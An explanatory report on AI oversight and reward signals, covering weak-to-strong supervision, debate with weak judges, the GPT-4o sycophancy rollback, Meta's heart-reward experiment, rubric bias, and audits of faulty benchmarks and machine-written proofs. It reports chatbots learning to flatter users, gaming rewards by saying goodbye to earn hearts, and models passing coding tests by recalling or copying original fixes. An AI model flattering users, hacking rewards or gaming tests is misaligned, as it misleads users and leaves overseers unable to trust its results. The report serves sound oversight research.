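One remedy for overoptimisation is to collect fresh labels as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but they calculated that spreading the same distance over k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k if α and β stayed constant.

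Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a version of it with few expert labels. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, learned to write short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert and gave each answer they reviewed a score with written reasons. A grader based on the same model as the one being trained scored the other answers.

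The gap in this study is between the untrained student and a student trained on the expert's scores for every answer, on the order of 100,000 scores in all.

| How the cheap grader learned | Stories: share of the gap recovered | Plans: share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions based on expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
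| Retraining on expert reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the grader worked well in both experiments. Better instructions helped with the stories, but for the plans they worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged.

When Ye and Benton retrained a grader only on the expert's scores, the student began to overoptimise within 200 training steps in every round. A grader that had also learned the expert's written reasons was much harder to overoptimise against. This suggests that developers could get more out of each careful label by asking for an explanation, which e-mail users don't give when they click "report spam".

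Even "few" labels meant thousands. The smallest retraining budget started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 per round. A person who took half an hour over each review would need 1,500 hours for the first batch. The versions that relied on instructions used about 3,000 reviews for the stories, mostly to choose between graders and to check whether overoptimisation had begun. The checks were necessary because overoptimisation began at different points in different runs and the damage was hard to undo.

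The expert was also much more capable than the student, so the study tests what happens when the expert's time is short. It supports Shlegeris's view that developers can do a lot with a limited number of careful verdicts, but it doesn't support the hope that the same methods work when nobody can give a careful verdict. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

### Weak models as judges

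Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judge with weak language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser than in the earlier trials where only the debaters could read the story. Recchia and colleagues add that even open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, was hard to beat reliably.

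Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, studied how an overseer's success depends on the gap in skill between it and the other side. They measured the gap in points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Their four games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other side became stronger.

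A developer could try to avoid large gaps by having each model oversee one that is only slightly stronger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that oversight succeeds 50% of the time across a gap of 400 points and 90% of the time across a gap of 100. The chance that four 100-point steps all succeed is then about 66%, which is better than one large step but still means failure in about a third of cases. Engels and colleagues also studied chains like this, which they call nested oversight.

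*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The baseline, called open consultancy, used the same proposer without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases.

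The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, so that a judge could not do well by accepting everything. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all scores only about 41%. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
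|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

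The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without checking it. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles itself and still benefited.

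Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. A developer would want this improvement most, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to give more like it.

With a critic present, these judges scored within 3 points of the critic itself. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and got almost the same labels. The judge is useful mainly if the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment hardly tests that case because nobody had trained the critic to win arguments.

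One critique produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the complexity theory of debate, longer exchanges let a judge settle harder questions, but these problems may have been easy enough to check after one objection.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the first pairing in the table fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given simpler instructions. The researchers did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment shows that debate can produce more accurate labels, but not that a system trained on them would improve. Training a system against such a judge would reward wrong answers that get past both the judge and the critic.

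### Is a small model like a person?

All these experiments assume that a weak model makes roughly the kinds of mistakes a person would. Burns and colleagues doubt this. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so a very capable one can probably predict well what people think, including what they get wrong. The students in the experiment hadn't been trained to predict the mistakes of small models. If human mistakes are easier to copy, training on human labels could turn out more like the test in which the supervisor's opinion appeared in every question and the students recovered almost nothing.

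People's mistakes can also depend on the system they are judging. The small supervisors labelled questions without seeing the student's answers, so those answers couldn't affect the labels. A person rating a chatbot has usually read its answer and may defer to it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even well-trained judges may assume a system is very competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Weak-to-strong experiments with fixed labels don't include this deference, so they can't show a student learning to influence its labeller.

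The model judges in the debate experiment resembled people more closely. The two that repeated the critic's opinion behaved somewhat like the raters in Bridgers and colleagues' study, who did worse when they saw a mistaken AI's reasoning and verdict.

The recovered gaps may also be too large because the GPT-4 models had probably been trained on human discussions of many of the questions during pretraining. When Burns and colleagues gave the largest models five correctly answered examples and no further training, the models did about as well on many language tasks as models trained on gold labels. The student may already have been able to answer the questions and needed the weak labels only to identify the task. For a task that no human can do, the pretraining data would contain no human answers to learn from.

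Burns and colleagues checked this with image recognition. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test pictures. The students used DINO, a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels and so had never seen the right answers. The larger student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on gold labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the model trained on gold labels. A smaller student recovered 58%. Earlier exposure to the answers therefore can't fully explain why students beat their supervisors, though it may still explain part of the gain on the language tasks.

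The similarity between human and model mistakes is harder to check. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-graders, aged about eight or nine, label examples for the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors.

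## Records from AI products and laboratories: ratings in use, and what is replacing them

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, much as mail users can report spam. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model trained partly on these ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

As well as complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

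OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. It also thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment. It published no comparison between versions with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

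OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, whereas the later account describes them as an additional reward in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the later account to mean that the company had never used the ratings this way before. He said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in comments collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

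OpenAI still finds the ratings useful, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because someone who approves of a flattering answer may have been misled by it. The spam button may work partly because it collects only complaints, and someone who reports a fraud has recognised it. Complaints can be misleading too, since people may give a thumbs-down to a correction they didn't want to hear.

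OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers tried it by hand. Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

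The company went ahead because users responded well. But the trial was unlikely to catch this fault, because it judged the model by the same kind of user approval that training had rewarded. If users like flattery, training on their ratings pushes the model towards it, and users then rate the model higher in the trial. The testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on user approval.

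OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually see through flattery, but it still measures what users think of the model.

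This fault was obvious within two days. An update that made wrong medical answers slightly more convincing might have passed the same tests, and users would have had little reason to complain. The episode shows that a company can miss a serious effect of its training, but we can't infer from it how often companies miss effects that users don't notice either.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta ran the controlled comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on about one answer in 1,000. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, just as some spam filters treat all unreported mail as good.

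They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
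| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one sample conversation, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

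The helpfulness score comes from a second reward model, which Meta trained on paid annotators' comparisons, so it has its own faults. Still, the pattern looks like overoptimisation.

The reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. It had learned which answers users give hearts to, which has little to do with whether an answer is true.

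The versions differed only in this weight, so the experiment shows that rewarding hearts caused the changes. The result for the middle version (p = 0.034) is less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial, although Meta had assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version. The effect of the larger weight is too big for this problem to matter much.

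### Do raters prefer agreement to correctness?

Heart and thumb ratings don't show whether people would choose a flattering answer over a correct one. Agreeing with the user is often the right response, so a fair test has to separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tried this on three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked for it themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study how values differ. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval. In two checks, the model and people gave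 the same verdict on whether an answer inappropriately agreed with the user about 92% and 93% of the time.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and some of it is justified. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't generally teach models to flatter. But a reward model trained mostly on users who are right may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

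The collections differ most on invalid claims about morals or relationships. For these, the preference for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So raters can reward agreement when it is wrong, but whether they do seems to depend a lot on who they are and what question they are asked. The figures also can't show why people preferred an answer, since the more agreeable one may have been clearer or more complete.

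Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly controlled whether the AI agreed with people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict.

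Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, their conviction rose by about 25% and their willingness to make amends fell by about 10%. People often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. The experiments still show that the same answer can distort someone's judgement and earn a better rating from that person.

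Someone whose own behaviour is in question may be a worse labeller than a paid stranger. The Chatbot Arena voters, who asked their own questions, fit this pattern on moral claims, although the three collections differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. With e-mail, the recipient was a better labeller than a stranger, because only she knew whether she had an account with the airline.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so quality checks based on agreement don't remove the resulting errors. The cross-validation in Microsoft's spam patent had the same weakness.

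### How a slight preference grows

A small tilt in the ratings can still produce a very agreeable chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They studied RLHF with its usual drift penalty. Suppose, as a simplification, that all agreeing answers to a false claim get one reward and all corrections another. The best policy then satisfies

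new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward.

Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters who see both kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. The standard reward model converts this preference into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. After training, the chatbot agrees 34% of the time with β = 1, 54% with β = 5 and 76% with β = 10, although the raters' preference is 55% in each case.

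By the same formula, if raters instead pick the correction 55% of the time, training with β = 10 cuts agreement from 30% to about 5%. The result depends mostly on whether raters pick the correction more or less than 50% of the time, as it did for the judge who ranked two spam filters.

Training has no flattery to amplify in a chatbot that never agrees with false claims, and it changes little in one that is confident of the facts. In the general case, answers of the same kind get different rewards. Strong optimisation can then increase flattery even if corrections score better on average, because a few flattering answers may have extremely high scores.

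In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favour of agreement were common and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration tested. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing flattery. But a developer who wants to penalise only mistaken agreement has to know which users are mistaken.

Ratings may not explain all the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a question from that user. With no further training, adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes flattery worse, though it had no evidence of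 a broad effect.

### Where rewards come from now

User ratings are only one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's list of rewards includes correctness and agreement with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Meta's experiment combined heart reactions from users with a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons and a safety model trained on experts' judgements. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each reward, so we can't tell how much its released models still depend on human raters.

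A reward can also come from another AI model that applies written principles or a rubric (a list of marking criteria). Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic published an early form of it, Constitutional AI, in 2022. When an answer can be checked mechanically, developers can instead run a program's tests or check a proof with software.

The training step can be the same in each case. In one common method, called GRPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's:

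advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four programs passes its tests and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful program has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes programs like the first more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

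Rubrics save people a lot of time, but they can carry the same bias as the ratings they replace. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour flattery. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for these values without mentioning flattery. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

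For each value, they trained one small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The emphasised rubric produced more flattery for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. The effect is modest, and they had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

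A rubric does have one advantage over a crowd of raters, because a developer can read it and delete the sentence about contentious corrections without having to guess what thousands of people had in mind when they clicked. The judge may still apply a well-written rubric badly, particularly to answers it doesn't understand.

Rewards based on tests and proof checkers depend less on anyone's opinion. Shapira and colleagues say that if such a reward favours bad answers, the fault is in how it was specified. For example, if a developer wants a program that sorts a list but tests only whether the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

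| Source of the reward | What it no longer needs | What someone still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Users or paid raters | Nothing | Each verdict |
| Principles or rubrics applied by a model | A person's time for every answer | The wording, and the model's judgement of each answer |
| Tests run on code | A person who understands the code | Tests that cover everything the program should do |
| Proof checkers | A person who can follow the proof | The statement being proved, and the checker itself |

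Tests and proof checkers can reward an answer that no labeller could have judged. In that respect they resemble the signature checks on e-mail. But they only work on tasks with checkable results, and the answer keys for such tasks sometimes contain errors. No such check exists for advice about a quarrel with a friend, where people's ratings seem least reliable.

### Approving work that AI has led

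AI laboratories increasingly face the same problem in their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of the work and that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. The person's approval is again a label, and the definition doesn't require her to understand what she approves.

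Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, and a Claude model may overestimate what another Claude model contributed. However, the index put the share at under 1% in February, when a rater that wrongly put 10% of all tasks in this category would have reported about 10%. If Anthropic used the same rater and standard in both months, a constant error of that size can't explain the August figure. The rater could still be wrong about newer kinds of work. Having the researchers involved rate a random sample without seeing Claude's verdicts would be a useful check.

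It is unclear whether laboratories use scalable oversight methods to help the people who approve such work. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case at a leading laboratory, but they don't describe a systematic search of company documents. Their statement is also hard to test, because laboratories needn't publish how they train or supervise their models. The two accounts from 2025 are consistent with it, since neither OpenAI's description of its rewards nor Meta's mentions debate or any AI help for raters.

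Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage where automatic reviews check AI agents' output and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have little choice but to use a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output.

Staff at both companies say they already rely on AI to check AI, which counts as scalable oversight if the term covers any such checking. But their remarks are informal and about everyday work. They don't describe a tested protocol like those in the experiments with human judges, or give figures for how many mistakes the reviewing models miss.

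Both companies publish some measurements of their automated research. OpenAI, for example, reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues object that this measure doesn't distinguish a person who understands the code from one who merely notices that it has failed. A low intervention rate could mean that the AI works well or that nobody is looking closely. Neither company has said what value of any of these measures would lead it to limit the work.

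Their own proposal is for independent auditors to pick a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much like a thesis defence. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on it would stop until somebody did. Because auditors would need to examine only a sample, the amount of auditing could stay modest even as the volume of AI output grows. An audit would show whether the people approving the research understand it, but it wouldn't find flaws that even a well-informed researcher would miss.

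## Audits of answer keys and machine-written results

Software tests and answer keys are labels too. People usually write them with more care than a mail user takes over the spam button, but some are still wrong. These errors matter little while systems are poor, but they account for a growing share of apparent failures as systems improve.

Suppose the key to a long exam is wrong on 5% of the questions. Spam has only two verdicts, so a wrong filter can agree with a wrong label, but here each question has so many possible answers that a mistaken system almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The system then fails every question with a wrong key, as well as any others it gets wrong. If k is the key's error rate and e the system's,

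share of failures with a wrong key = k ÷ (k + (1 − k)e)

| System's true error rate | Measured error rate | Share of its failures with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% | 21% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |

The answer key is the same in every row, so someone who checks only the questions a system failed could conclude that a tenth of the key is wrong or that most of it is, depending on how good the system was.

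### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. The model passes the task if its fix passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own solution.

OpenAI put together the SWE-bench Verified task set in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that a model called o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.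 They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that weren't in the task description. One original fix corrected three faults, and its tests checked all three, but the task description included only one.

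The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the engineers saw only tasks selected by a model's failures. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%. An audit of failures is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because a model that exploits one passes. Correcting only the tasks a model failed can therefore raise its score but not lower it.

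Some models also passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. A model may therefore score high on a faulty key because it has seen the key, much as a filter that copies its users' mistakes gets a perfect score from them.

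### A second try with a newer test

In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. It withdrew the advice in July. By then the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken.

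The engineers had to form their own opinion from the task, the tests and the original fix before they could see the filter's analysis. This was sensible, given how much a mistaken AI verdict had misled the raters in Bridgers and colleagues' study. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so it isn't clear how often they would have called a sound task broken. No one reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, and if 5% of those are broken too, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 37%. Mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would have helped with both problems.

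This audit did look for lenient tests. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which do the most harm when developers use tests as rewards in training.

The scores suggest that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks rejected all honest work, no honest model could score above 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Lenient tests probably explain some of this. Another reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, is that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because of this copying.

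### Errors that expert reviewers missed

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets a point if the answer is correct.

Experts reviewed every problem before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In another early estimate, Epoch AI put the error rate at 7%.

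Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them. The corrected set came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were fixed and 12 dropped, together 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4.

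Random sampling avoids the bias of checking only failures, yet it still underestimated the error rate here because it measures only the errors that reviewers can recognise. Part of the difference may come from a broader definition of an error, since the 42% could include minor repairs. But the rate of fatal flags alone was nearly five times the higher of the early estimates.

The likely reason is time. A reviewer has to solve the problem to confirm an answer from scratch, which may take days, but he only has to read line six of a solution to confirm that it divides by zero. AI critics had mixed results in the experiments with human judges, but a critic that points to a specific flaw suits this job well. Epoch doesn't say in either notice whether its review started from answers that models had got "wrong", as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did.

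Secrecy may have made the errors last longer. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also means fewer people can notice a mistake. OpenAI, which funded the work, has exclusive access to part of the set.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if the faulty problems hurt all models about equally. Even so, faulty problems can understate the gap between two models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the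 old version, and the 13-point gap would have shrunk to about 8.

A developer who only wants to rank two models can check just the questions where they disagree, as in adjudicated differential comparison. To estimate how much of the answer key is wrong, she needs a random sample that includes questions the models passed, and reviewers who can spot the errors.

### What a proof checker covers

An open problem in mathematics has no key. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten such problems, each unsolved for at least ten years, by its model Astra. With them came proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It works roughly like this:

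1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean.
2. A person or a model writes the proof as a series of steps.
3. A program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and results already proved.

An author who can't yet prove a step in Lean can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will issue a warning and continue with the rest of the proof. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's ten proofs contained no "sorry".

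A proof that Lean accepts can still prove the wrong statement. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, which is easy to overlook. It therefore means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept the proof, and only a reader who knew what the conjecture meant would object.

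The risk is greater if the same system writes the statement and has to prove it, because a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove also makes the proof more likely to pass. For the August results, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then turned each argument into Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs don't guarantee that all ten results prove what they claim to, though he thought things looked good so far.

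Epoch AI had the same difficulty with a test of 68 unsolved problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the statements in Lean, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. These passed a first review, but Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that mistakes may remain.

Even so, Lean greatly reduces the work left for people. A mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but can skip the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. For a question about whole numbers, the statement and definitions may take a few lines. In more abstract fields the definitions can be long, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means.

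### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. Only some came with Lean proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The prompt told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

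If 1% of the attempts at the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve had produced a convincing but false proof that passed OpenAI's checks, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or one in ten. When most attempts fail, a checker can reject 99% of the failures and still let through a lot of errors. Lean protects against this very well, provided the problems are stated correctly.

Well-known mathematicians reacted with astonishment. Alex Kontorovich said that one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of primes, would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Steven Strogatz singled out a new theoretical bound on the time computers need to multiply matrices, which lowers an exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. These are informed opinions about how important the results would be if correct, but nobody could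 have refereed hundreds of papers in a day or two.

Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which draws on an article in The Conversation, reports that others needed corrections to errors that affected their results. The article's author writes that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the famous results and got the reply that the result was a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the proof, since an older model may be unable to follow it.

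thezvi argues that verification must have been pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now. He has a point about the most famous results, which plenty of people will read. It's less convincing for an obscure problem with ten specialists in the world, and three withdrawals in the first days set only a lower limit on the number of wrong papers.

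### Judges who have already solved the problem

Experts can judge a model's answer much better when they already know an answer that the model couldn't have seen. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) describes First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians based on this principle. They collected ten research problems that they had recently solved but not published, encrypted their solutions, released the problems on 5 February and planned to reveal the solutions eight days later. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

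Grading still takes judgment when one solution is already known. After a formal grading of AI answers, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a few were correct but very different from the human authors' proofs, and that others were correct but strange or clunky. A grader who only compared answers with the key would have marked the very different ones wrong.

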